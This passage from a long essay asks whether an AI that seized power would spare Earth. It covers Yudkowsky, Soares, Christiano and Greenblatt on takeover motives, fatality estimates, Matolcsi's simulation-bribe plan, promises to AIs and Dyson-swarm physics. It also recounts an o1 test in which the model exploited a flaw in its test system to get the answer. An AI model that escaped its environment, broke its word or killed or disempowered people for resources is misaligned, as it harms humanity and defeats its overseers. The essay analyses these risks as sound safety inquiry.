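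Bardi estimates that 30 to 40% of Earth's ice-free land is poor for solar power but decent for people, so even machines that stayed on Earth would want the deserts first. But he expects them to keep some of the equatorial regions and mine whatever minerals remain. There would be fewer people, and they might have to recycle the ruins of the old civilisation or go back to farming. He also hopes that AIs will be merciful and remember who created them, which is separate from the argument about the size of space.

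### A small price is still a price

Yudkowsky's answer, in his 2024 MIRI essay, starts with the same fraction that Schmidhuber uses, about one part in 2.2 billion. He applies it to the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, and gets about $77. Arnault would hardly miss $77, but he won't send it to you for that reason alone.

An AI can take both the Sun and Earth. If it leaves a gap in its solar collectors to keep Earth lit, it has slightly less energy for everything else it wants. An AI with no interest in anything on Earth has no reason to accept even that loss. Trade with humans would not necessarily give it a reason either, because comparative advantage does not rule out conquest.

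Several readers objected that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only that Arnault's wealth does not explain why he would spend $77 on one particular thing, even though he can spend it on anything he likes. If Arnault spent $77 on everything anyone suggested, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are far more possible purchases than that.

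Other readers thought the comparison unfair because people would be asking to keep something they already have, not to be given a present. That difference would matter to a person with a conscience or an AI that respected property, but not to an AI that was indifferent to people and had no law to fear.

The comparison refutes the claim that AIs will spare Earth because space is big, but it does not show that AIs will be indifferent to humans. Yudkowsky adds that if AIs did care about humans, human survival would not depend on space being big. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion bodies need 800 billion watts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food would take perhaps a hundred times as much, because crops store so little of the light that falls on them, but that is still less than a thousandth of the sunlight.

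The argument assumes that some AI would try to capture all the sunlight. An AI with modest goals might take a few billion watts and stop. Yudkowsky thinks developers would be disappointed with such an AI and build a more ambitious one. He also points to a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into software that had failed to start. Instead of giving up, the model found a flaw in the test system, started the software itself and got the answer.

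That example shows persistence, not an unlimited desire for resources. A chess program competes for every pawn, but it stops when the game is over. Yudkowsky's better argument is that an AI with a hundred different goals will probably have at least one that it could always advance with a little more energy. An AI that avoids effort might also build a successor that doesn't, to save itself work. The optimistic view also requires that every powerful AI have limited ambitions, or that those that do restrain the rest.

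### Earth is where the machines would start

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, gives more reasons in *But why would the AI kill us?* One is that an AI could burn plants and animals as fuel. He recalls, without having checked recently, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area.

If that holds for land in general, burning everything alive there would release around 2 × 10²² joules. A finished Dyson swarm would collect that much in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so an AI that already had one would gain almost nothing from burning Earth's forests. But humanity would take more than 30 years to use that much energy at its present rate, so the forests could be very useful fuel for an AI that had just taken over and was still building its first factories.

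Soares thinks a faster start would let an AI reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of reach. On Ord's figures, a month's delay would lose the AI about a quarter of a galaxy. That is only one part in 60 billion of the affectable universe, but far more than the fraction of one star's light that falls on Earth. The main loss from sparing Earth would therefore probably be the delay, because the AI would have to build its first industry more carefully, or somewhere less convenient, to keep the pollution and heat from killing everyone.

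Humans might also be a threat to such an AI, because a species that has just built one superintelligence could build another that might be able to fight the first. Soares suspects that killing everyone would be easier than watching them forever. Carl Shulman disagreed in the discussion below the essay, arguing that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human using few resources compared with those needed to keep the humans alive. Shulman seems right about an AI with a large industry, but a new one with a few data centres and many enemies would be more dangerous because it would not yet have the resources for the police.

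### Would a slight concern for people be enough?

Paul Christiano, who developed an influential method of training AI on human feedback, replied to Soares's essay that an AI would need to care only a little about people to spare Earth. He estimated that leaving people alive would take between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that to protect the environment, help aliens, or honour gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Christiano expects advanced AIs to have messy preferences too, and thinks they could easily come to care a little about the civilisation that made them.

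Yudkowsky agrees that a tiny amount of care would save us, but he doesn't think it would be easier to produce than full care. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, he compares it to a computer that runs Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time and an old operating system for the rest. Someone would still have to write all of Windows 11. Similarly, an AI that cares slightly about people needs a correct idea of what people are and what is good for them, just as one that cares completely does.

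The comparison with Windows 11 is strong if developers have to specify human welfare exactly, but weaker if care can arise as a by-product of training. An AI might pick up some decency from human writing, whereas software like Windows 11 has to be written deliberately. Leaving people alone is also a simpler aim than giving them the best possible lives, so an AI that misunderstood happiness might still understand "do not kill them or wreck their planet".

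Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something similar to humans, rather than humans themselves, and would build an improved imitation of us, which he counts as killing us. He says even people who wanted to preserve nature might change it deeply, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. A superintelligence fond of people could similarly want to improve them.

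There is also a dispute about whether a slight preference leads to a slight share of resources. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* wrote that if he valued peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, he would not spend 1% of his fruit budget on apples. He would just eat peaches. An AI that mildly liked Earth but could get more of what it wanted from a quarter of a galaxy would take the quarter of a galaxy. It would spare Earth only if:

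*Value it places on sparing Earth > value it places on what the delay and lost sunlight would cost*

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the essay, replied that by "slight" care he meant enough to satisfy such a condition. He thinks this much care is fairly natural, because people do not judge everything by the final arrangement of matter. Even fairly strict utilitarians probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His reply makes the argument consistent, but it also makes the requirement harder to meet, because even a billionth of an AI's resources can be an enormous amount for it to give up.

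In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that if AIs with the wrong goals seized effectively all power, there is about an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He puts the chance that they would have a motive strong enough to protect people from industrial expansion at about 70%. The motive might come from the AIs' own preferences or from a deal with someone else who cared about humans, such as aliens they met later. A commenter who accepted the general reasoning put the chance of even a small motive at no more than 10 to 15%. Neither estimate is based on data, and the gap between them shows how little anyone knows about what such an AI would want.

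A small motive might also fail because of timing. An impatient AI might consider a month's delay a serious loss. Christiano most fears a war between powerful AIs, in which being a few days faster could decide who wins. Sparing people would be a trivial loss for the AIs as a group but might be ruinous for a single AI.

The greatest difficulty for a reserve is that an AI could keep people alive without preserving Earth. Greenblatt notes that an AI that cared only a little about people might boil the oceans and put them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as uploads. He estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, while uploads might take about a trillionth. An AI that wanted people to survive using as few resources as possible would choose the uploads. It would leave biological humans on Earth only if it also cared about how they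 wanted to live.

### An AI that suspects it is in a simulation

Even an AI indifferent to humans might spare Earth if it thought someone was testing it. Bostrom discussed a version of this idea in *Superintelligence*, and David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) turns it into a plan.

Suppose a civilisation like ours builds an aligned superintelligence and settles much of the universe. It could then run many simulations of worlds where AI is about to take over, realistic enough to fool a young AI. If a simulated AI protected its humans, the simulators would reveal themselves and give it ten real planets, whereas an AI that harmed its humans could expect at most a server to run on.

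An AI that took over our world would not know whether it was in one of these simulations. If it cared only about how many planets it controlled, it would face this choice:

| | If it is in such a simulation | If it is in the real world |
|---|---|---|
| It spares Earth | Gains ten planets | Gives up one planet |
| It takes Earth | Gains none | Keeps one planet |

If *p* is the probability that the AI is in a simulation of this kind, sparing Earth is the better choice when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above one in eleven, or about 9%. With a larger reward, a smaller probability would be enough. The simulators might have to offer much more than ten planets to an AI that cared about delay, but Matolcsi thinks they could offer that much.

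He asks for something very close to a human reserve. The AI would prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, then change its own goals so that it and its successors let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It could do as it liked with the rest of space. It would have to make this change before it became clever enough to find out whether it was in a simulation, because an AI that knew it was in the real world would expect no reward.

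This is ingenious but difficult for a young AI, which would have to bind far more intelligent successors to a promise they would have good reason to regret. That is the alignment problem its makers had just failed to solve. Matolcsi expects the AI to need a solution anyway, so that its successors share its other goals.

Soares objected that civilisations like ours might almost never succeed. If success required 75 coin tosses in a row to go the right way, the odds against it would be about 4 × 10²² to one, roughly the number of stars in the affectable universe. The few successful civilisations could then barely secure one star for each failed one, even if they gave up everything they had. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are anywhere near that bad. He also argues that the simulators need not share our exact history, since a civilisation that resembled ours 200 years ago and then made better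 choices could also run the simulations.

Soares also thought that successful humans might prefer to use their planets for something else. Matolcsi answered that only a few of them would have to contribute, and promised to do so himself if he lived to see that future. But he listed other ways the plan could fail. The AI might think of many possible simulators who wanted different things, or it might refuse to give up a real planet for people it had never seen. It might also kill billions while taking over, because it valued winning quickly more than the full reward. The simulations would also raise a moral problem, since the people in them might suffer. Matolcsi would fill those worlds with actors or unconscious copies if possible, and otherwise offer the inhabitants a good afterlife.

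The simulation argument gives an indifferent AI some reason to leave Earth alone, and that might be enough if the AI would give up little by doing so. Relying on this argument would be reckless, because it depends on how an unfamiliar mind would reason about a question that people have not settled.

### Could people make a deal in advance?

People could strike a more ordinary bargain with the AI while they could still switch it off. They might promise it a large share of the universe if it left them the rest, or agree to let it grow into a superintelligence if it promised to look after them. The AI could believe their promise while they had the power to keep it, but the offer would tempt the AI only until it could take everything.

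Yudkowsky and Soares reject the bargain in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people evolved a sense of honour because they dealt with the same neighbours repeatedly, and that training is unlikely to give an AI one. Once an AI became superintelligent, nobody could punish it for breaking its word. A young AI might also promise sincerely but be wrong about what its later self would do, just as few adults feel bound by promises they made when they were four.

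They compare the problem to buying a used car. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing, and the dealer wants $8,000. Buying makes sense only if the chance that the car works is above 80%. But a dealer who can see that you know nothing about cars will offer you the broken ones. An AI could offer people tools for checking its honesty, but people would then need to know whether they could trust the tools.

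A deal could work if each side could inspect the other's reasoning and check that it would keep its word. MIRI's researchers designed a program called FairBot that cooperates with another program only if it can prove, from that program's code, that the other will cooperate too. Two FairBots always cooperate, even if their programmers wrote them in different languages. Superintelligences might make binding agreements with each other similarly. People cannot yet inspect an AI well enough to do the same, so a deal made in advance with an indifferent AI would be risky. Better inspection methods would reduce the risk, but people would need them before giving up control.

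### Survival without control

Some writers now think that AIs will probably take nearly everything and that people will survive on what is left. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers this a likely result of the current course of AI development, provided that AIs care about people at least slightly. It argues that people might live very well on their small share. Farmers keep animals in misery because it is profitable, but a mature superintelligence would have no use for human labour and so no reason to exploit anyone. Once it had decided to keep people, it could easily run their home well. But people would lose any chance of growing into something as powerful as the AIs.

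However, the essay's "future of humanity" might not include any biological humans. The author adds in the discussion below it that a very stingy superintelligence could let everyone now alive die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives. Humanity would survive in a sense, but this would not satisfy anyone hoping for a reserve.

Greenblatt is less optimistic about the people alive at the time. He guesses that a takeover by AIs with the wrong goals would cause human extinction about 25% of the time and kill about half of all living people on average. Many of those deaths would happen during the takeover, when a weak AI might kill people to secure its position. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that people would survive long even if AIs obeyed their users, because people would gradually hand over control.

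Soares does not rule out that a small remnant of humanity could survive. He told Christiano that people might get a computer made from a spare asteroid, a place in an alien zoo, or even a star if they were lucky. He had not thought much about which was most likely, because he cared far more about losing the rest of the universe. But which of these outcomes occurs is most of what matters to someone who wants to save a planet for biological humans.

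Schmidhuber's optimism is justified only if every AI strong enough to take Earth stops wanting more or finds the planet more trouble than it is worth. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction requires only one powerful AI with an open-ended goal, if nothing stops it, but that AI's concern for people must also be absent or aimed at the wrong thing. Christiano and Greenblatt's view requires that concern to be real and strong enough for the AI to accept a delay when it would lose the most by waiting. For a reserve, the AI must also care about Earth, since keeping people there would mean giving up more resources than keeping them anywhere else.

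## Could Earth stay habitable while the Sun's energy is harvested?

An AI that wanted people to stay on Earth would have to collect the Sun's energy without making the planet too dark or too hot. A Dyson swarm could cause either problem, depending on where its collectors orbit. Collectors closer to the Sun than Earth would block sunlight from reaching the planet, while those farther out would let the sunlight through but radiate part of their waste heat back towards Earth.

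Nobody is close to building a swarm large enough to affect Earth's habitability. Orbital computing is still limited to plans and prototypes. Even if SpaceX launched all million data-centre satellites it has proposed, and each carried 1,000 square metres of panels, together they would block at most 0.0008% of Earth's sunlight.

### Why the light would go suddenly

Armstrong and Sandberg would place their collectors at about Mercury's distance from the Sun. Half of Mercury's material would be enough to surround the Sun there with iron plates half a millimetre thick. They assume that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into useful power, and that it takes five years to turn mined rock into orbiting collectors. Dismantling Mercury would then take 31 years and 85 days, but most of the mining would happen in the last four years because each batch of collectors powers the mining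 of a much larger one.

Sunlight on Earth would fall even later. The last loads of rock would become working collectors in about year 36. By then the collecting area would have grown from one square kilometre to about 4 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, nearly tripling every year on average. At that rate, the swarm would block about 1.4% of the Sun's light four years before full coverage, 4% three years before, 12% two years before and 35% one year before.

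People could watch Mercury shrink for decades, but anyone who waited for the daylight to fade before objecting would be too late, because a swarm that blocked 1% of the Sun's light would already produce about 60 billion times as much power as humanity uses now. The daylight could also fade years earlier if, as Armstrong and Sandberg expect, the collectors are film about 0.001 millimetres thick on a network of stiffer struts, since builders could then surround the Sun long before Mercury ran out.

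The swarm would have to release nearly all the energy it caught as heat, apart from whatever it stored or beamed away. Earth might therefore receive almost as much energy as before, but as infrared, which plants cannot live on. Much of that infrared would warm the upper air and not the ground, which makes the surface temperature hard to predict, but forests and farming would end at any temperature. This is why Yudkowsky, in his essay for MIRI, imagines people asking for sunlight "not transformed to infrared".

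### Collectors beyond Earth's orbit

Placing the collectors beyond Earth's orbit would let sunlight keep reaching Earth. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) looks for an arrangement of solar panels that Earth could survive. He calculates how hot panels at a given distance would get before they gave off as much energy as they absorbed, and does the same for Earth, given the light and heat that would reach it. He finds that only a sphere beyond Earth's orbit could keep the panels cool enough to work well while life on Earth continued, and that Earth would still need some artificial temperature control.

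A complete sphere would be fatal unless it was very distant. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* puts the warming at 140°C, and a short calculation gives nearly the same figure for a black sphere just outside Earth's orbit. A closed sphere can lose heat only from its outer surface, so each square metre there must give off as much power as the sunlight falling on the inside. At Earth's distance that takes a temperature of about 394 K, or 121°C, close to the 400 K that pv magazine quotes from Peters's paper. The inner surface would be about as hot, and its heat would reach Earth from every direction. A ball has four times as much surface as cross-section, so Earth would receive four times as much heat from the sphere as it receives in sunlight:

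*New temperature = 288 × (1 + 4)^¼ ≈ 431 K, a rise of 143°C*

Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight but would absorb nearly all the sphere's infrared. Accounting for this difference, which the estimate above ignores, makes the rise about 175°C. Even a shade that blocked all sunlight could not keep Earth habitable, because the sphere's heat alone would be more than five times what Earth now absorbs from the Sun.

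Building the sphere farther from the Sun reduces Earth's warming only slowly. To warm Earth by no more than 1°C, a complete black sphere would have to be about 20 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, a little beyond Uranus. Its area would be about 2,700 times that of a sphere at Mercury's distance.

As a compromise, Peters proposes a partial swarm of panels 2.13 times as far from the Sun as Earth, near the inner edge of the asteroid belt. It would cover 22% of the sphere at that distance and turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity, about 15.6 × 10²⁴ watts. The panels would warm Earth by less than 3°C and need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about 40% of the mass of Mercury. According to pv magazine, Peters concludes that a sphere beyond Earth's orbit would not endanger life, which may be true of the partial swarm but cannot be true of a complete sphere near Earth.

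The 3°C figure depends on which way the panels radiate their heat. If they radiated equally from both faces, a similar calculation would give 5 to 10°C of warming. Peters's design puts a black surface on the outside, which should send more of the heat away from Earth. The black surface would help much less in a closed sphere. The model in *Dyson Spheres* (2020) includes the average number of times that light emitted by the inner surface crosses the interior. A more reflective inner surface leads to more crossings, and light can hit a planet on each one. With 78% of the sphere open, most of the heat would escape on its first crossing.

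A sunshade that blocked about 4% of the sunlight could offset 3°C of warming, so Peters's swarm looks survivable. It would still make the nights brighter. If the panels scattered 5% of the sunlight that hit them, Earth's night side would receive about 3 watts per square metre, roughly the brightness of a lit office and more than a thousand times that of a full moon. Darker panels would reduce the glow, but the agreement would have to limit it if people wanted to keep the reserve's moths and its view of the stars.

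### How large a gap would Earth need?

Collectors near the Sun need far less material, so builders would probably prefer to put them there and leave a gap for Earth's light. Yudkowsky puts the loss at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, the share that falls on Earth. The gap would have to take up a larger share of the collecting surface than that, because sunlight comes from a sphere 109 times as wide as Earth rather than from a single point.

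Light reaches Earth from the whole face of the Sun, in a beam that starts out 1.39 million kilometres wide and narrows to the width of Earth. Mercury's average distance is 38.7% of the way along. The radius of the beam there is:

*0.613 × 696,000 + 0.387 × 6,371 ≈ 429,000 km*

A sphere around the Sun at that distance has a radius of 57.9 million kilometres. If the gap is a circle that moves with Earth, its share of the sphere is:

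*(429,000 ÷ (2 × 57,900,000))² ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵*

If the collectors instead leave an empty band all the way round, so that Earth has its light wherever it is in its orbit, the share is:

*429,000 ÷ 57,900,000 ≈ 0.7%*

If the Sun were a point, the beam's radius at Mercury's distance would shrink to about 2,500 kilometres, and the band would take up only 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere. Because the Sun is a disc, people on Earth would see only a thin strip of it through a band that narrow and would get less than 1% of the usual light. A moving gap of the same width would let through about one part in 30,000 of the usual light.

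The necessary gap shrinks as the collectors get closer to Earth:

| Collectors' distance from the Sun | Moving gap, share of the sphere | Fixed band, share of the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of Earth's | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4% |
| Mercury's | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7% |
| Venus's | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.2% |
| 99% of Earth's | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.01% |

Yudkowsky's figure is the least sunlight that builders could give up. Most of the light that passes through a gap near the Sun misses Earth, though a second layer of collectors farther out could catch much of it. With only one layer, at Mercury's distance, builders would give up 30,000 times Yudkowsky's figure for a moving gap and 16 million times for a fixed band. In his comparison with Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, the equivalent sum rises from $77 to $2.3 million for the moving gap and $1.3 billion for the band.

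Even giving up 0.7% of the Sun's output would add less than three minutes to Armstrong and Sandberg's six-hour launch of probes to every galaxy within range. A moving gap wide enough to keep the Moon lit as well would take up 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, so preserving moonlight would require very little additional energy. Whether an AI would give up even this much depends on its goals.

### Heat from the rest of the swarm

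A gap of the right size would restore normal daylight, but would not by itself make Earth habitable. Earth would also face the outside of the swarm, a warm surface stretching across 45 degrees of sky. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, about two-thirds of the energy never becomes useful power, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. If the swarm gave off that heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive its ordinary sunlight plus infrared carrying two-thirds as much power, and would warm by about 50°C. If the swarm also used the remaining third nearby and released it as heat, the warming would be about 70°C.

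This is a more serious problem than the lost energy, but builders could solve it. They could point the broad faces of their radiators away from the plane of Earth's orbit. Or they could hang a sheet of reflective foil between Earth and the Sun, with a hole in the middle for the sunlight. At 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where a spacecraft can stay between the two using little fuel, the sheet would have to be about 1.3 million kilometres wide, nearly as wide as the Sun. Its area would still be only about 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm's. Someone would have to keep it in position permanently, because sunlight would push on it and Earth would begin to overheat if it drifted away.

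### Mirrors and lamps

Builders who did not want a gap in the swarm near Earth's orbital plane could use mirrors to send sunlight to Earth by another route. Engineers have long considered using very large reflectors in space to manage Earth's climate, and *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (McInnes, 2026) lists several such proposals. But no arrangement of mirrors can look brighter than the Sun's surface, so to give Earth full daylight, a mirror would have to look as large in the sky as the Sun does. At 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, it would have to be at least 14,000 kilometres across, slightly wider than Earth. The mirror would also need a clear view of the Sun, so the swarm would still have a gap, but the gap could be somewhere more convenient, such as above one of the Sun's poles, with a chain of mirrors to carry the light to Earth.

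Lighting Earth with lamps would take much less energy than leaving a moving gap for sunlight. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Lamps that turned half their electricity into light would need twice that to replace it, or about one billionth of the Sun's output. A moving gap at Mercury's distance would take 15,000 times as much. The lamps could use even less power by leaving out wavelengths that plants and people do not need. An AI that wanted biological humans to survive on as little energy as possible might well close the gap and use lamps instead.

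Earth's residents should refuse to replace sunlight with an artificial lamp if they have any choice. A lamp goes dark when a single system fails or its owner turns it off, so its operator could easily threaten the whole planet. If the collectors instead leave a gap for sunlight, the gap stays open unless someone moves a collector into it. A lamp might be a good emergency reserve for a planet that normally uses the Sun.

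### Keeping the gap open

Collectors in ordinary orbits cannot cover the rest of the sphere and leave the fixed band empty. Every orbit around the Sun lies in a plane through the Sun's centre, so a collector that passes north of Earth's orbital plane must also pass south of it, and crosses the plane twice on each circuit.

A moving gap is more practical. A collector at Mercury's distance travels at about 48 kilometres a second and would cross the gap in about five hours. A flat collector could stay in its orbit and let the light through by turning edge-on to the Sun for those hours, like a slat in a blind, and then turning back. The method fails if the collector can no longer turn.

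Collectors that did not orbit could leave a fixed band open. McInnes analyses reflectors so light that the pressure of sunlight holds them up against the Sun's gravity, which requires a weight of no more than about 1.5 grams per square metre. Armstrong and Sandberg's iron plates are about 2,600 times too heavy, and even a bare iron film 0.001 millimetres thick would be five times too heavy. Aluminium stays reflective at 15 millionths of a millimetre, so a light enough mirror is possible in principle, but it could carry very little equipment.

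The Sun's gravity and light pressure weaken at the same rate with distance, so a reflector that can hover at one distance can hover at any other, and it will drift if something nudges it. Close to the Sun, the balance is unstable. McInnes finds that a dense cloud of reflectors can stabilize itself. The reflectors nearer the Sun dim the light for those behind them, so one that drifts outward gets less push and falls back, while one that drifts inward gets more push and moves out again. He calculates this for a uniform cloud and adds that the cloud's own gravity and scattered light can change the result. A cloud with a clear band through it would need a separate analysis. The Sun's slow natural brightening would also push hovering reflectors outward unless they adjusted.

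### Debris and repairs

A swarm that nobody maintained would eventually destroy itself. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, works for Breakthrough Listen, a search for alien technology, and wanted to know whether alien swarms could outlast their builders. The average time before a collector hits another is roughly:

*Collision time ≈ orbital period ÷ (2π × share of the sphere covered)*

For a complete swarm on random orbits at Earth's distance, this is about two months. Destruction would be much faster, because each crash produces many fragments moving fast enough to smash other collectors. In Lacki's simulations, these fragments grind down the whole swarm in about two days.

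A competent builder would not use random orbits. Lacki suggests circular belts, one at each distance from the Sun, with the tilt changing gradually from one belt to the next so that neighbours move in nearly the same direction. The planets would still disturb the belts. Jupiter's gravity gradually stretches steeply tilted orbits into long ellipses that cross other belts, and Lacki estimates that this would wreck an untended swarm at Earth's distance within a few hundred thousand years. Thinning out the swarm would only delay the collisions. *Dust to Dust* (2026) estimates about a million years between collisions for a sparse swarm of planet-sized screens around a Sun-like star, and notes that one tiny fragment can shatter a large screen.

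Debris from the collectors could be worse for people on Earth than the collectors themselves. A half-millimetre-thick plate broken into grains a hundredth of a millimetre wide can block about 75 times as much light as it did whole. If a little over 1% of Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm were ground that fine, the dust would have as much light-blocking area as the entire intact swarm. Unlike a collector, dust cannot turn edge-on to let sunlight through when Earth passes. Sunlight would push the smallest grains out of the Solar System, but they would cross Earth's orbit on the way.

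Maintenance could prevent all this. Lacki calculates that collectors might not need fuel, because they could steer by reflecting sunlight. A heavy collector at Earth's distance from the Sun, with a tonne of material per square metre, could change its speed by up to 140 metres a second in 1,000 years. That may be enough if it corrects disturbances early, since they take tens of thousands of years to build up. Robots could also recycle wreckage into new collectors, but they would have to do so for as long as the swarm existed. Lacki wonders whether self-copying robots that mine solid bodies for extra material might evolve to ignore the swarm and let it fail.

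Lacki also considers removing the planets that disturb the swarm, which would be much worse for a reserve. Taking Earth apart would use only a few days of the Sun's output, whereas throwing Jupiter out of the Solar System would use decades of it. Jupiter is the main source of disturbance at most distances from the Sun, but Earth disturbs collectors near its own orbit on a timescale of about 330,000 years. An AI with a complete swarm might therefore want to remove Earth even if it had no interest in Earth's sunlight or minerals. Lacki thinks it would be easier to keep the planets' orbits nearly circular and the collectors' tilts below about 39 degrees, though such a swarm would miss the light that leaves near the Sun's poles.

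### Losing the light a little at a time

The gap could also close through many small intrusions, without a disaster or a decision to close it. Suppose many digital minds owned collectors, and one of them left a square kilometre of panel in the gap. The panel would block about two trillionths of Earth's sunlight, too little for any instrument on Earth to detect, so its owner could truthfully say it made no difference. But six billion such panels would block 1% of the sunlight and cool the planet by about 0.7°C.

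A rule against harming Earth would be hard to apply to any one of these owners. It would be better to limit their combined effect, measured at Earth, with one limit for lost sunlight and another for added infrared. The Sun's brightness already varies by about 0.1% over its 11-year cycle, so 0.1% would be a reasonable limit for lost sunlight, and a loss of that size would cool Earth by less than a tenth of a degree. Residents could check the readings with their own satellites, without having to understand the swarm or trust its owners. They would still need the guarantor to make owners move their panels if a limit were exceeded.

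## How long could an Earth reserve last?

*Sanctuary for Humans* proposes setting Earth aside forever, but without intervention the planet will not stay habitable that long, because the Sun brightens as it ages. Schröder and Smith (2008), in *Distant future of the Sun and Earth revisited*, put the increase at 1% every 110 million years, or about 10% over the next billion. Land plants will probably die out within two billion years, and conditions would become dangerous for people before that.

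### Starvation or heat

A slow carbon cycle acts as Earth's thermostat. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, and rainwater dissolves some of it, reacts with rock and carries the products to the sea, where they form limestone. These reactions speed up in a warmer climate, so as the Sun brightens, they remove more carbon dioxide from the air and weaken the greenhouse effect. Plants will run out of the carbon dioxide they need if this effect is strong enough to keep Earth cool, and will eventually overheat instead if it is not.

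In 1982 James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that land plants would last only another 100 million years. Ten years later Ken Caldeira and James Kasting raised this to 900 million, because maize, sugar cane and some other plants can live on far less carbon dioxide than most. Most later studies stayed near a billion years until 2024, when Graham, Halevy and Abbot's *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* raised the estimate to between 1.6 and 1.86 billion. Recent data suggest that the reactions with rock that remove carbon dioxide from the air depend only weakly on temperature, which would make plants more likely to die from heat than from lack of carbon dioxide. Graham and his colleagues also set the temperature limit for plants at 65°C instead of the usual 50°C. One grass can stay healthy through weeks of ten-hour exposures to 65°C, but only if its roots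 carry a certain fungus infected with a certain virus.

Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, accounted for similar reactions on the ocean floor. In an unfavourable case, these reduced the estimate by about 300 million years, but more than a billion years still seemed likely.

*Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) gives the newest estimate, using a three-dimensional climate model where earlier studies used much simpler ones. At one extreme, with a perfect thermostat, plants starve for lack of carbon dioxide in 1.35 to 1.84 billion years, depending on whether cacti and similar plants can live on a tenth of the amount that maize is thought to need. At the other extreme, with no thermostat, most land plants overheat in 1.68 billion years and the last of them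 in 1.87 billion. The upper figures agree well with the 2024 work, though the limit for cacti is a tentative guess. In another three-dimensional model, a runaway greenhouse that would evaporate the oceans starts after only 1.1 billion years.

These dates are for plants, including desert grasses that can tolerate harsher conditions than people can. If falling carbon dioxide kept Earth's temperature constant, its concentration would drop to about 135 parts per million within 500 million years, below the minimum usually assumed for most plants, including trees, wheat and rice. If carbon dioxide did not fall to offset the warming, the average temperature would rise from 15°C now to 28°C in a billion years and 36°C in 1.5 billion, when being outdoors would be deadly across much of the planet.

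Oxygen may run out too. *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere* (2021) calculates that it will fall below 1% of its present level in about 1.08 ± 0.14 billion years, and people would suffocate before then. The date may be too early, because the calculation assumed that warming speeds up the removal of carbon dioxide by rock weathering more than recent data support. An unmaintained reserve might therefore last between 0.5 and 1.5 billion years.

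Much later, the Sun will become a red giant. Schröder and Smith expect it to reach about 256 times its present radius in 7.6 billion years and swallow Earth. *The fate of Earth during the Sun's giant phases* (2026) uses newer models of the tides that would drag Earth inward and finds that the planet will probably escape. *An Earth-Mass Planet and a Brown Dwarf in Orbit* (2024) describes a planet that seems to have survived this stage around another star. Earth's survival would not help its residents, because even on a wider orbit the planet would receive more than 1,000 times as much sunlight as it does now.

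### A shade between Earth and the Sun

The easiest remedy is to block the extra light. In a billion years, that would take a shade covering about 9% of the Sun's face as seen from Earth. Placed 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, the shade would need an area of about 14 million square kilometres, roughly the size of Antarctica. *The search for a strategy for mankind to survive* (2008) calculates that blocking 46% of sunlight would be enough in five billion years, when the Sun will be 1.84 times as bright as it is today.

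Engineers have already designed small sunshades to offset present-day global warming. *A Zero-Radiation Pressure Sunshade for Supporting Climate Change Mitigation* (Borgue and Hein, 2021) reports that most would weigh 10 to 100 million tonnes, and proposes one that would weigh 620,000 tonnes. Most designs are heavy partly because sunlight would push a very light shade out of position. *Deflective Sunshades* (2026) proposes aluminium shades that need less mass because they turn the light aside instead of blocking it. These designs typically dim the Sun by about 2%. Even five times the mass of the heaviest would equal about a quarter of the world's annual steel production.

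A shade would also slow the loss of carbon dioxide by keeping rocks cool. If volcanoes became less active, residents could replace the missing carbon dioxide by heating limestone. Graham and his colleagues put the volcanoes' output at 7.5 trillion moles a year, or about 330 million tonnes, which is less than 1% of what people emit now.

Losing the shade a billion years from now would warm Earth by about 13°C, based on Haqq-Misra and Wolf's figures for air with today's carbon dioxide. That would be catastrophic, but the oceans would take decades to warm fully, leaving time to launch a replacement. Deliberate misuse might be worse. *The search for a strategy for mankind to survive* suggests adjusting the shading by region, for example to protect polar ice, and an operator who could do that might also be able to ruin one country's harvests.

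A sunshade is the best remedy for a reserve because the residents could plausibly build and run it themselves. But it would sit about four times as far from Earth as the Moon does, so if the reserve's border were closer than that, the residents would need a right to build beyond it.

### Moving Earth

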